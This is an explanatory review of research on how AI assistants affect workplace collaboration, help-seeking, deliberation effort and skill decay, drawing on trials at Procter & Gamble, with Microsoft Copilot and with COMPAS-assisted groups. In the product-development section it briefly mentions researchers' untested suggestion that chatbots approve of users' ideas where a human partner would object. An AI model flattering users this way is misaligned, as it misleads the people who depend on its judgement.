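# How AI assistance affects collaboration between people, the effort of deciding, and the retention of skills

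## The two questions and how they are studied

AI assistance at work can change how much people interact with one another, how hard they think before deciding, and which skills they keep, as well as the speed and quality of their work. For example, an employee in a purchasing department has to write to a supplier about a late delivery and is unsure what the contract allows. A few years ago she would have asked the colleague at the next desk, but now she asks a chatbot and finishes the letter fifteen minutes sooner.

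She has also skipped a conversation and the work of going through the contract herself. The first question, about contact, is whether people who can ask a machine turn to each other less or gain time and reasons to talk. The second, about ability, is whether she can still do this work without the machine. Her deliberation effort, the time and attention she puts into reaching or checking a decision, links the two.

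Much of the effect depends on how she uses the chatbot. If she treats its answer as one input and writes the letter herself, she is taking AI advice, meaning a suggestion, answer, alert or score from a machine that a person may accept, change or reject. If she has the chatbot write the letter, she is delegating, which means letting the machine do all or part of a task. Long before chatbots, researchers similarly divided help between people into "instrumental" help, which shows someone how to solve a problem, and "executive" help, which supplies the solution.

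### Asking a machine or asking a colleague

Help-seeking is asking a colleague for advice, feedback or information about a work problem. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, describe a "help-seeker's dilemma": people who ask for help admit that they don't know something and take up someone's time, and they may look less competent and owe a favour afterwards. A chatbot is private and always available, and its user owes no favour in return.

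Substitution is the prediction that AI answers questions a colleague would have answered, so the two people never have the exchange. This would weaken trust between them, because people at work build trust partly through small requests of this kind. Chow and colleagues describe a 1986 inquiry by Kelley and Caplan into the star performers at Bell Labs, the American research laboratory. Kelley and Caplan found that the stars had built networks of colleagues with whom they traded ideas and help, not the superior cognitive ability they had expected to find.

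The rival prediction, complementarity, is that AI use and contact with people rise together. The employee might spend her fifteen minutes talking to someone. Her colleague, with fewer routine interruptions, might be more patient with the questions that still reach him. The chatbot's answer might raise a new question that only someone who knows the supplier can answer. Or she may want company after a day of typing to a machine, a possibility that Chow and colleagues take from earlier research on workers' need for affiliation.

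Both predictions can be right in the same office if people take quick factual questions to an AI assistant but have more long discussions with each other. Contact can also increase for bad reasons, such as when colleagues need messages and meetings to interpret or correct poorly checked AI output, now called "workslop".

### Why unused skills fade

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list or the chatbot that read the contract, to reduce the mental work a task requires. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trade-off psychologists have described: the aid improves performance on the task at hand but reduces unaided memory and skill for whatever the person handed over.

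Lack of practice is the most likely reason. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 data points from 53 articles about trained skills that people then stopped using. The loss grew from almost nothing just after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, and it was larger for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis, covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on skills with a motor component. It criticises the earlier reviews for relying on few studies, most of them with short gaps without practice. The evidence that skills decline is therefore stronger than any estimate of how much a person loses over years. People who work with AI also rarely stop using a skill completely. The purchasing employee, for example, still reads the answer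 and may notice when it looks odd.

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* what fading skills mean for people who supervise machines, using examples from industrial process plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they cannot think how to automate, which mostly means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

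Taking over requires manual skill, which loses its fine timing without use. A formerly experienced operator may overcorrect, set the process swinging around its target, and then be unable to tell whether the strange readings come from the fault or from the correction. Diagnosis requires knowledge of the plant, which is harder to recall the less often people use it. It also requires a current picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that picture, but an operator called in by an alarm has to act at once. Because something is already wrong by then, the operator needs more skill than on an average day, despite having had little recent practice.

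The people who monitored automated plants in Bainbridge's day had once run such plants by hand. She warned that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She proposed that operators take control by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The most successful systems, which almost never need a human, might require the most spending on training.

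She wrote mainly about delegation but applied the argument to advice as well. An operator who follows a computer's instructions reacts more slowly than one who works out the sequence of actions, and "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'".

The history of calculators is a reason to be cautious about applying all this to AI. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculator use improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. They also suggest that generative AI might differ because earlier tools handled storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas a chatbot can do the composing. They treat this as a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support, which seems right.

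### Lost skills, missing skills and missed errors

Deskilling is losing an ability because a machine has taken over the work. Never-skilling is failing to acquire an ability because a machine did the work during training. The purchasing employee risks deskilling if she has read contracts for ten years, while a trainee who starts the job with a chatbot risks never-skilling. Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, add mis-skilling, in which people adopt a machine's errors or biases.

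Researchers can look for deskilling by comparing a person's present performance with their past performance. To study never-skilling, they have to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it, because a trainee has no earlier level to fall from. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, conjectures that never-skilling is the less visible of the two and reports that there is still no direct evidence of it in clinical trainees.

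A single unaided test may not show whether a skill was lost or never learned. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points out that a doctor who has forgotten a pattern of illness can fail in the same way as one who never learned it. He predicts that the doctor who once knew the pattern should relearn it faster. Seniority does not fully protect a doctor, because an experienced doctor who meets an unfamiliar illness is a beginner in that area. Greengrass thinks the deciding factor is whether a person tries to work out the answer before receiving it, not whether the help comes from a machine or a colleague. On that view, a colleague who always hands over the solution is no better for an employee's skill than a chatbot.

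Two further terms describe errors that even a fully skilled person can make while the machine is on. In automation complacency, people monitor a machine that usually works less closely, so they notice its failures late or not at all. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

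Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. If the chatbot misstates the notice period and the employee copies the mistake into her letter, the bias has led to a wrong action. If the chatbot leaves out a penalty clause and she overlooks it as a result, the bias has led to an omission. Both errors become more likely if months of good answers have made her complacent and she has stopped checking, but this doesn't prove that she has lost the ability to read a contract.

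### What researchers measure

Messages and meetings are the most direct records of contact between people. Email and calendar logs show what large numbers of people did over long periods, without relying on memory. But they miss unscheduled conversations in person, and researchers cannot tell from counts alone whether people had a useful discussion or spent an hour fixing low-quality AI-generated work.

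Other researchers ask people what they would do. Chow and colleagues have participants read short invented work scenarios and then rate, on a five-point scale, whether they would value, seek and incorporate a named colleague's feedback. Researchers can then change one detail of the scenario at a time. But stating an intention takes little effort, and whether people actually ask for feedback depends on whether the colleague is free, whether the deadline allows it and how the last request went.

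Researchers usually measure deliberation effort by how long someone spends on a case and whether they open the documents behind the machine's answer. Time is an ambiguous measure, since a slow decision may reflect care or confusion and a fast one may reflect expertise or neglect. It is more informative when researchers also know which advice was wrong and can see whether the extra time went into catching those errors.

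The direct test of a skill is unassisted performance, how well a person does the task with the machine switched off.

### Four ways of making the comparison

Whatever researchers measure, they need something to compare it with. Imagine a firm with two offices that is about to buy chatbot licences.

In a randomized trial, researchers use a lottery to decide which employees get a licence for an AI assistant. The two groups start out alike apart from chance differences, so a later gap between them is an effect of the licence. This is the strongest design for showing cause, but it has two weaknesses that matter here. First, employees with and without licences work together, so a change in one person's habits affects people in the other group, for example through the messages they receive. Second, a trial that lasts an afternoon cannot detect the loss of a skill over two years. Randomization also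 doesn't improve the measure, so a trial that measures stated intentions shows only an effect on intentions.

A natural experiment relies on an accident instead of a lottery. For example, the service might fail for a week, or one office might receive its licences six months before another because of a quirk in a supplier's contract. Researchers then compare how the two offices change over that period. The conclusion holds only if the offices would otherwise have changed in parallel. Researchers can use data from earlier months to make this plausible, but they cannot prove it.

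A before-and-after comparison studies the same workplace before and after it starts using AI. It is cheap and can cover years, which makes it attractive for studying deskilling. But the result also reflects everything else that changed in those years, including workload, staffing and the difficulty of the cases. Margondai and colleagues report this objection from medicine, where patients in the earlier and later periods may differ in ways that affect the outcome.

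Surveys can measure things that logs do not record, such as loneliness, trust, or why someone stopped asking other people for help. They provide weak evidence about cause, because people who choose to use AI heavily may already have differed from those who do not. They are even less reliable for detecting lost skills, because someone who always works with AI has had no chance to notice the loss.

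### Performance with the machine on and off

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, separated effects "with" a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects "of" it, which remain when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a pianist who keeps better time while a metronome is ticking. Listening to the pianist play with the metronome does not show whether the pianist's own sense of rhythm has improved.

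*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) includes a simple formal model in which the skill a learner builds, z, depends on effort, e, and the intensity of AI use, a, written z = L(e, a). Effort has a cost, κ, which the learner can avoid by relying on the AI. More AI use raises the skill that practice yields for a learner who makes the effort anyway, but not for one who lets the AI replace that effort. Output rises in both cases, just as route suggestions can make a weak taxi driver more productive without making the driver more skilled. Of two people with identical results, one may therefore be gaining skill while the other loses it, and only a test without AI can tell them apart. The model also implies that learners who expect such a test will practise for it, so an announced test may show more skill than a surprise one.

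People can get good results with AI assistance while their unaided skill grows, holds steady or shrinks. Greengrass notes that conditions that make learning effortful can also strengthen retention, so an easy, successful session may even be a bad sign.

The time-saving frame means presenting or judging delegation by the minutes it saves on the present task, without counting effects on later ability. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, describes a common version in medicine, in which AI takes over repetitive and administrative work and so may free doctors' time for complex reasoning and for patients. That may well happen, but the claim needs evidence that the time is saved and that doctors spend it as promised. It also assumes that the repetitive work was not serving as practice. Bainbridge thought it often was, and that automating the easy parts of a job could make the difficult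 parts harder.

How much the omission matters depends on the task. If nobody will ever need to do the task by hand again, losing the skill matters little, and the minutes saved are a fair summary. The loss matters more where the AI may be unavailable or wrong, or where somebody has to judge its output. The purchasing employee, for example, might have to read a contract herself when a supplier disputes the chatbot's reading of it.

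## Product developers and advertising teams: AI in place of a teammate

People work in teams partly because colleagues bring ideas and knowledge they lack. Two large randomized trials tested how far AI can replace a colleague. In the first, employees of a consumer goods company developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot. In the second, people recruited online made advertisements with either another person or an AI agent, a program that can edit shared work as well as chat.

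### One day at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 791 Procter & Gamble employees, some in commercial roles and others in research and development (R&D). They attended a one-day online workshop between May and July 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair had one commercial and one R&D employee, who worked together over a video call. The AI was a chatbot built on GPT-4, and everyone who received it had an hour of training first.

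The problems came from the employees' own business units. One was how to persuade consumers who had never tried a certain form of product to use it routinely. Each person or pair wrote down five ideas, chose one and developed it into a full proposal. The company promised to show the best proposals to the heads of the units. About three evaluators scored the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10, without knowing which group it came from.

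The table gives quality and positive feelings in standard deviations above the results for people who worked alone without AI. The time figures come from the 2025 working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, because the journal article has no result for time.

| Group | Proposals | Quality | Share rated in the top tenth | Positive feelings | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | baseline | 5.8% | baseline | baseline |
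| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 | about the same |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 | 16.4% less |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 | 12.7% less |

The best-known finding is that individuals with AI matched pairs without it. The individuals scored 0.13 standard deviations higher, but the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a lead of about 0.1 for the pairs to one of about 0.35 for the individuals. The experiment therefore found no clear difference, though a large advantage for the pairs is unlikely. The individuals also used less than half as much total working time, since a pair took about as long as one person and occupied two. The task was short, and the working paper's figures imply that a typical person working alone without AI finished in about 25 minutes.

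Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as those written without it (nearly 900 words against about 380), but two findings suggest that the evaluators weren't just rewarding length. Among people without AI, longer proposals did not score higher, and the AI groups' five initial ideas were already better before anyone wrote them up. The evaluators were business and engineering students or recent graduates, and they agreed with each other only loosely. Their scores measure how promising an idea looked on paper, which is quite different from how well a product would sell.

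Individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than individuals without it. Pairs with AI scored only 0.15 higher than pairs without it, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). Dell'Acqua and colleagues use these figures to estimate how much of AI's benefit overlaps with a teammate's. If AI only did things that a teammate does not do, it should help individuals and pairs equally. Since it helped pairs less, about 60% of the individuals' gain might come from AI doing what a partner would otherwise have done. They call the estimate indicative, and it is very uncertain because the true gain for pairs could be zero or twice the measured 0.15.

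Pairs with AI produced the largest share of outstanding proposals, with 15% of theirs in the top tenth. Their lead over individuals with AI just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the evidence for their lead over pairs without AI is weaker still (p = 0.19). The researchers also took up this outcome during the analysis and had not made it a main question beforehand, so the result supports running another trial more than it supports reorganising a company.

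### What AI changed in the proposals

Procter & Gamble pairs commercial and R&D staff because they tend to see different solutions. The evaluators rated each proposal on a seven-point scale from commercial to technical. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff wrote more technical proposals and commercial staff more market-oriented ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical, and this did not lower their quality.

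A human partner did not reliably have the same effect. Proposals from pairs without AI clustered towards the technical end or the commercial end, which suggests one partner's view often prevailed. Proposals from pairs with AI formed a single, more even spread, although the change was moderate.

AI also helped people with little experience of the task. Among employees who rarely develop products, pairs without AI scored about the same as individuals without AI (+0.02), while individuals with AI scored 0.32 higher. Such help would normally come from a more experienced colleague. The researchers did not test these employees afterwards without the chatbot, so nobody knows whether they had learned anything about product development or only did better while using it.

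The groups with AI picked the best of their own five ideas roughly 37% of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without AI. The AI groups still ended with better proposals because their ideas were better to begin with. To explain the worse choices, Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that chatbots tend to approve of what users propose, whereas a human partner objects, and that people may know ideas less well if they did not come up with them on their own. Neither explanation has been tested, and the participants may not have used AI to choose.

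Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text, and some kept none. Participants whose proposals consisted entirely of AI text had sent the AI about 24 prompts on average, so they may have put a good deal of thought into directing and checking text they did not write.

Participants rated their feelings before and after the task. Enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose more with AI than without it, and anxiety, frustration and distress fell by about 0.23 standard deviations in both AI groups. Individuals with AI felt at least as positive as pairs without it. However, everyone had signed up for a company programme about generative AI, so those who got to use it may have been pleased simply to have the chance. Most partners also hardly knew each other, and mood after one session is a poor measure of what people get from colleagues they have known for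 years.

Procter & Gamble gave money to a Harvard Business School AI institute during the project, and one of the researchers, Karim Lakhani, had earlier been a paid consultant to the company. The team registered its questions about quality and professional boundaries before collecting data, which limits how much these ties could have influenced the main results.

### Making advertisements with a person or an AI agent

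*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) gave AI a more active role than the Procter & Gamble chatbot, which produced text in a separate window. Ju and Aral built an online workspace in which two partners could chat, edit the text of an advertisement and choose or generate its image. They randomly assigned each of 2,234 Americans a human partner or an AI agent running on GPT-4o, without telling them which. The agent could do everything a person could except submit the finished advertisement. Participants had 40 minutes to advertise a think tank's annual report and could win $100 for producing many good advertisements.

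The participants made 11,024 advertisements. People with an AI partner submitted about 5.8 each, 50% more than the average of about 3.9 per person in human pairs. A human pair still produced more in total, about 7.6, than one person working with AI.

Ju and Aral infer that an AI agent can partly substitute for a second person. Their experiment cannot show whether this is true because nobody worked alone. If a person working alone would also have made 5.8 advertisements, the agent did not increase the quantity, and the human pairs lost time coordinating. The rules may have contributed to that loss, since both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission, while a person with an AI partner could submit alone. On the other hand, Ju and Aral excluded 83 human pairs, 14% of the total, because one partner dropped out. AI agents do not drop out, so the comparison leaves out this advantage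 of working with them.

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. Text made with AI scored 0.32 points higher, and images made with it scored 0.14 points lower. AI partners also made the texts more alike, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues found the same for proposals written with AI. This similarity is a drawback for a company that wants many different ideas to choose from, even if the average idea improves. The weakness in images may not last, since both experiments used models from 2024.

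People sent 56% more messages to an AI partner than to a human one. With AI partners, the share of messages about the content or organisation of the work was nine percentage points higher, and the share of social and emotional messages was eleven points lower. A typical request to an AI partner was for a picture of a professional-looking person at a desk, while people in human pairs apologised for going to get coffee and debated whether blue or green would look better. People with AI partners also made 73% fewer changes to the text themselves. Their partners wrote 58% of it, compared with an average of 50% in human pairs, which is true by definition because the two shares add up to 100%.

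The small talk that people skipped with AI may not all have been wasteful. In the human pairs, people who sent a larger share of social messages produced more advertisements, so some of that talk may have helped them coordinate. With AI partners, the share of social messages had almost no link to the number of advertisements, and more social talk went with lower-rated text and images. Ju and Aral write that task-focused communication produced better results in human-AI teams, but their evidence doesn't establish this because they randomized the partner and not the style of conversation. More capable or more motivated people may have written more direct messages and also done better work.

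The human pairs were also an imperfect model of colleagues, because they were strangers who met for 40 minutes. Only 57% of them recognised that their partner was a person, and the rest thought it was an AI or were undecided. Among people with an AI partner, 94.5% recognised it. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,258 people, apparently the same ones, in which the researchers prompted the agents to show high or low levels of the main personality traits. If they were the same people, Ju and Aral's results average over AI partners that behaved quite differently.

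To test the public's response, Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where the advertisements appeared 4.9 million times. Those from human-AI teams and human pairs did about equally well in click rate, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. The margin of error rules out a difference in click rate larger than roughly 6% in either direction.

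Advertisements with better-rated text attracted more clicks, about 3.5% more for each extra rating point. Ju and Aral estimate that the better text from AI partners raised the click rate by about 1%. They also suggest that better images lowered the cost per click, but this effect was at best marginally significant and was no longer clear once they accounted for the type of team. For the think tank, having a human or an AI partner made little difference to how each advertisement performed.

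### Groups that share one AI adviser

Companies can also keep the team and give it an AI adviser. One argument for this, which also applies to cockpit crews, is that several people should notice more of the AI's mistakes than one person would.

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this before chatbots were common. They asked online workers to judge from short profiles whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Each profile came with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool that several US states have used. After practice cases with feedback, 93 people judged six cases alone, while 92 groups, which started with three members each, discussed six cases in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer. Each correct answer earned a 40-cent bonus.

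The researchers measured over-reliance as how often the final answer agreed with the AI when the AI was wrong, and under-reliance as how often it disagreed when the AI was right. Groups agreed with the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, so they over-relied more and under-relied less. Their accuracy was not significantly different. COMPAS was right on only 57% of the cases in the pool, so people who followed it more closely would lose through its errors most of what they gained from its correct answers.

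Judging from the chat logs, this seems to have happened because some members took the AI's prediction as the starting point for their own view, and groups whose members disagreed used it as a tiebreaker. Discussion did have some benefits. Groups that overturned a wrong prediction were more confident about doing so, and the groups' accuracy differed less between Black and white defendants. Groups whose members judged cases in more varied ways relied on the AI less but were no more accurate.

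Agreement with the AI is a rough measure of how much people followed it, because they may have reached the same answer without it. Everyone saw the prediction together with the profile, so the researchers could not tell what people thought before seeing the prediction. Assignment was not fully random, because anyone who waited more than five minutes for a group to form judged the cases alone. Anonymous workers deciding about strangers for small bonuses also have less reason to argue than a jury or a medical team.

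Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, improved on this by asking each member for a private judgement before showing the AI's prediction. They trained a new prediction model on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier crimes. The model was 66% accurate overall but only 48% accurate for those defendants. To encourage more argument, they added a chatbot to some groups' discussions as a devil's advocate. It challenged either the model's prediction or the majority's opinion, and either asked questions only at the start or kept responding to what members wrote.

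A chatbot that challenged the model's prediction and kept responding helped groups rely on the model more appropriately, mainly in the kinds of cases the model had been trained on. The improvement was weakest in unfamiliar cases, where it would have been most useful because the model was often wrong. Challenging the majority view had no clear effect. Groups that argued with the responsive chatbot made the best decisions but gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork, so a company that judged such a tool by user satisfaction might remove the version that worked best.

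Natali et al. (2026) distinguish groups that deliberate before seeing the AI's advice from groups that start with it, and this order may matter too. Someone who has already defended a view in front of others has a reason to question a prediction that contradicts it, whereas a group that starts with the prediction may never hear the opposing case. Judging by the reoffending experiments, discussion alone makes people follow an AI adviser more. Discussion helps them catch the adviser's errors only if something in the process makes them challenge its advice.

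### Can a company do without the teammate?

In the Procter & Gamble experiment, the researchers decided who worked alone, so the results do not show whether people with AI choose to do so. The experiment also did not measure whom participants would have liked to work with, or whether they contacted colleagues less in the following weeks. Records of help-seeking in daily work are better suited to showing whether people with AI turn to colleagues less.

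A fair comparison also has to account for the number of people, because two employees working separately with AI produce two proposals, while a pair produces one. If each separate proposal has a 7.7% chance of reaching the top tenth, and the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.923)², or about 15%, the same as for a pair with AI. On this rough calculation, splitting up the pair gives the company a second proposal without reducing its chance of getting an outstanding one. But somebody then has to recognise the better of the two, and people with AI were worse at picking out their best ideas.

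The calculation covers only the first step of product development, writing a proposal. The participants did not have to take their proposals through testing, manufacturing and months of revision, when the commercial and R&D departments must cooperate anyway. That cooperation may be easier for two people who worked out a plan together than for two who each arrive with a finished plan, but neither experiment followed participants long enough to find out.

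Replacing a teammate with AI can also disrupt the people who remain. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory experiment in which AI outperformed humans at a task, but the team's overall performance fell because trust and coordination suffered. The individuals with AI in their own study had no human teammates to coordinate with, so the study could not detect this disruption.

The individuals who matched the pairs were also experienced. They had been at the company for about twelve years on average, and small teams of commercial and R&D staff normally develop products there. They could judge the chatbot's suggestions using knowledge they had probably gained partly from colleagues in the other department. The experiment does not show how well someone would do after twelve years of working alone with AI.

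## Office workers: email, meetings and asking colleagues for help

Much of office workers' contact with each other goes through email and video calls, which leave detailed records. In a large randomized trial, people with an AI assistant spent less time on email than people without one, but they answered about as many conversations and spent as long in meetings. The evidence on whether AI users ask colleagues for help less often is weaker, because it comes mostly from what people say they would do.

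### Email and meetings with Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's programs for email, video meetings and documents. It can draft email replies and summarise a long email chain or the last ten minutes of a meeting. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial of Copilot with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, conducted between September 2023 and October 2024. A lottery decided which workers received a licence, and Microsoft's software logged the activity of both groups. Nobody had to use Copilot, and workers in either group could use other AI tools, such as ChatGPT.

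In the latest revision of the paper, 80% of the workers with a licence used Copilot in the second half of the trial, and it saved them about two hours a week on email. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a summary of that version, puts this at roughly 17% of their email time. Among everyone offered a licence, whether or not they used it, email time fell by about 1.4 hours, or 12%. A company buying licences for all its staff should expect a saving closer to 12%, because some of them won't use the tool.

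The May 2025 version gave a much larger saving of 3.6 hours a week, or 31%, for people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks. Being offered a licence saved 1.3 hours, almost the same as in the newest version, so the gap comes from who counts as a user. To get 3.6 hours, the researchers credited the whole saving to regular users, as if someone who used Copilot every third week had saved no time. Occasional users probably did save some time, so two hours is the more believable estimate.

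Both estimates depend on how the software measures time. It treats emails opened less than 15 minutes apart as one session, so it can count the gaps between them as email time even if the person was doing something else. Copilot users also handled their email in fewer sessions, so part of the recorded saving may be other work that no longer fell between two emails and was no longer counted as email time.

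The May 2025 version has the most detail on contact between colleagues. The table shows what changed for people offered Copilot, compared with those who were not.

| Weekly measure | Average before the trial | Effect of being offered Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | 0.1 fewer (not significant) |
| Time in video meetings | 5.2 hours | 5 minutes more (not significant) |
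| Time in recurring meetings | 2.3 hours | 1.5 minutes more (not significant) |
| Documents completed as main editor (regular Word users) | 0.76 | 0.03 more (not significant) |
| Time in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 hours | 1.4 hours more |

The estimates are fairly precise. Based on the published standard errors, the effect on meetings was probably between no change and ten extra minutes a week, and the number of conversations people answered is unlikely to have fallen by more than about 2.5%. People seem to have handled the same correspondence in less time, and the number of replies gives no sign that they corresponded with fewer people.

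This counts against the idea that AI quickly replaces contact between colleagues, but only for the kinds of contact the researchers counted. They could not read any messages, so they could not tell an email asking for advice from one confirming a meeting time. Their main results also leave out chat messages and in-person conversations, where many people would ask a quick question. If someone asks Copilot what a meeting has just covered instead of asking the person next to them, no figure in the table changes.

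Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft at the time. Dillon and colleagues state that the company reviewed the paper for privacy concerns and that the researchers had full discretion over the results. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, which were all interested in adopting Copilot early, so the results may not apply to more reluctant employers.

### Why meetings stayed the same

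Dillon and colleagues think people changed the habits they could change alone. An employee can sort her inbox differently without telling anyone, but she cannot shorten a meeting unless the other attendees agree. During the trial, each firm could buy at most 300 licences, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Few companies had worked out how teams should reorganise their work around AI.

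Another possibility is that Copilot made meetings more useful, so people got more done in them instead of ending them sooner. That should have changed the kinds of meetings people attended, but the researchers found little sign of this. People with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which is a choice a person can make alone. The share of meetings that people joined late or left early rose by half a percentage point, from 31%.

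The researchers also tried to test their explanation that the need to coordinate held people back from changing their meetings. If it were right, people with more Copilot users around them should have changed their meetings more, but they did not. However, even in the half of the sample with more such colleagues, only 37% of close coworkers had a licence on average, so few whole teams could have agreed on new habits. The explanation is reasonable, but this trial could neither confirm nor refute it.

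When regular Copilot users led a document with several contributors, they finished it about three days (25%) sooner, even though they did not meet any less. They were no faster with documents they wrote alone. Copilot may have sped up the shared documents by helping users keep track of colleagues' edits.

On average, licensed workers used Copilot in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their industry or earlier work habits did. In firms where use was high, a larger share of users also used Copilot in meetings, which suggests that it becomes more useful in meetings when several people adopt it. A trial that gave licences to scattered individuals may therefore miss most of the effects of giving AI to an entire department, including whether its members talk to each other less.

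### Would people still ask a colleague?

Chow and colleagues asked 248 American office workers to imagine preparing a presentation due the same day. They read short scenarios about four kinds of task: thinking up ideas, getting feedback on the work, looking up information, and seeking reassurance about their own view of the work. After each scenario, they rated how interested they were in a colleague's feedback.

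In four of the 36 scenarios, one for each task, the person worked without AI. The other 32 covered the same four tasks with AI and varied three details: whether the AI assisted or did the task itself, whether it was a general chatbot or one with access to the company's files, and whether colleagues could see the exchange. Almost every participant rated eight scenarios with AI and two without. Since the same people rated both kinds, the comparison does not depend on whether sociable people use AI more.

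Participants were less inclined to turn to a colleague after using AI. Their ratings were 0.24 points lower on the five-point scale, which is what would happen if about one rating in four dropped by a single point. They also felt less comfortable involving the colleague and more inclined to work without them, with a combined fall of 0.25 points. The effect depended on the task:

| Task | Fall in help-seeking with AI | Distinguishable from chance? |
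|---|---|---|
| Thinking up ideas | 0.41 | Yes |
| Getting feedback on the work | 0.26 | Yes |
| Seeking reassurance | 0.17 | No |
| Looking up information | 0.12 | No |

Participants were already the least inclined to ask colleagues for facts, which may explain why the fall was not largest for factual questions, even though a chatbot can often answer them completely. Some said they did not want to bother people with questions they could answer themselves. One participant expected better new ideas from AI than from coworkers. Relying on AI for ideas could be a disadvantage for an employer that wants variety, since AI made proposals and advertisements more alike in the experiments with product developers and advertising teams.

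Participants still leaned towards involving a colleague even for looking up information, where the average rating across scenarios with and without AI was 3.62, above the middle of the scale. One said they would value a colleague's help but would "need it less". Chow and colleagues combined valuing, seeking and using feedback into one score, so a fall of 0.24 points does not show how many fewer questions people would ask.

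The design also has some weaknesses. Everyone rated a scenario without AI first, so about half of the ratings without AI came when participants were freshest. Ratings tended to fall a little as people went on, though the trend was weak. The researchers adjusted for a steady decline, but this may not remove an effect specific to the first scenario. Participants could also see that the scenarios differed mainly in the use of AI and may have guessed what the researchers expected.

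The larger problem is that participants only stated what they intended to do. The typical participant spent 37 seconds on each scenario and did not have to interrupt anybody or admit to a real colleague that they were stuck. Chow and colleagues also recruited only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. They cite a 2026 Gallup poll in which 30% of American employees used AI that often. Employees who rarely use AI might respond differently.

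Self-reports also suggest that people who use AI ask colleagues for less help. Chow and colleagues cite a survey by Yu and colleagues in which service employees in China who worked more closely with AI reported asking for less help, apparently because they felt better able to manage. In another study they cite, by Zhai and Qu, people who got help from AI instead of a colleague felt more independent and less indebted, and then turned to AI more often. Engineers at Anthropic have also said they ask its AI model, Claude, before they ask colleagues. These reports help explain why people might prefer AI, but they are poor evidence of how much contact between colleagues has fallen, because few people count the questions they ask.

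### Delegating to AI, and using it where colleagues can see

Having the AI do the task did not reduce help-seeking any more than having it assist. Ratings were 0.04 points higher for delegating, which could easily be chance. Chow and colleagues suggest that both kinds of help meet the need that would have led someone to ask a colleague. If so, whether people take AI advice or delegate may matter a good deal for their skills but little for how often they talk to each other. However, participants only read about delegating. Someone who has actually delegated work may understand it too poorly to discuss it, or may need a colleague to check it, and a scenario cannot reproduce either situation.

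Giving the chatbot access to the company's files made no clear difference overall. This is surprising, because a chatbot that can search old project reports should be able to answer many questions that otherwise only a colleague could. In a follow-up analysis, participants felt slightly less connected to colleagues when such a chatbot looked up information and slightly more connected when it gave feedback on their work. Chow and colleagues treat both differences as tentative.

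Whether colleagues could see the exchange mattered much more. Help-seeking was 0.31 points higher when people used AI in a shared workspace than when they used it privately. Half of the AI scenarios were private and half shared, so the average fall of 0.24 points implies that private use lowered help-seeking by roughly 0.39 points compared with working without AI, and shared use by only about 0.09. Most people at work still use AI privately, so the larger figure probably better reflects current habits.

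Participants said that a shared workspace would save them from explaining the problem from the beginning and would show that they had already tried to solve it. They also said they would not have to admit to using AI, because their colleagues would already know. Some workers worry about admitting this. Chow and colleagues cite research in which people judged coworkers who used AI to be lazier, less competent or less trustworthy.

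A company should still be careful about making everyone's AI use public because of this result. In the scenarios, colleagues could already see the question, so the person asking did not have to decide whether to expose it. Employees who dislike showing their ignorance might avoid a shared chatbot or open a private one on their phone. A colleague who receives a link to a long exchange with an AI also has to read it before helping. Chow and colleagues propose that the AI could summarise the problem and help the person write a clear request, so the helper would have less to read.

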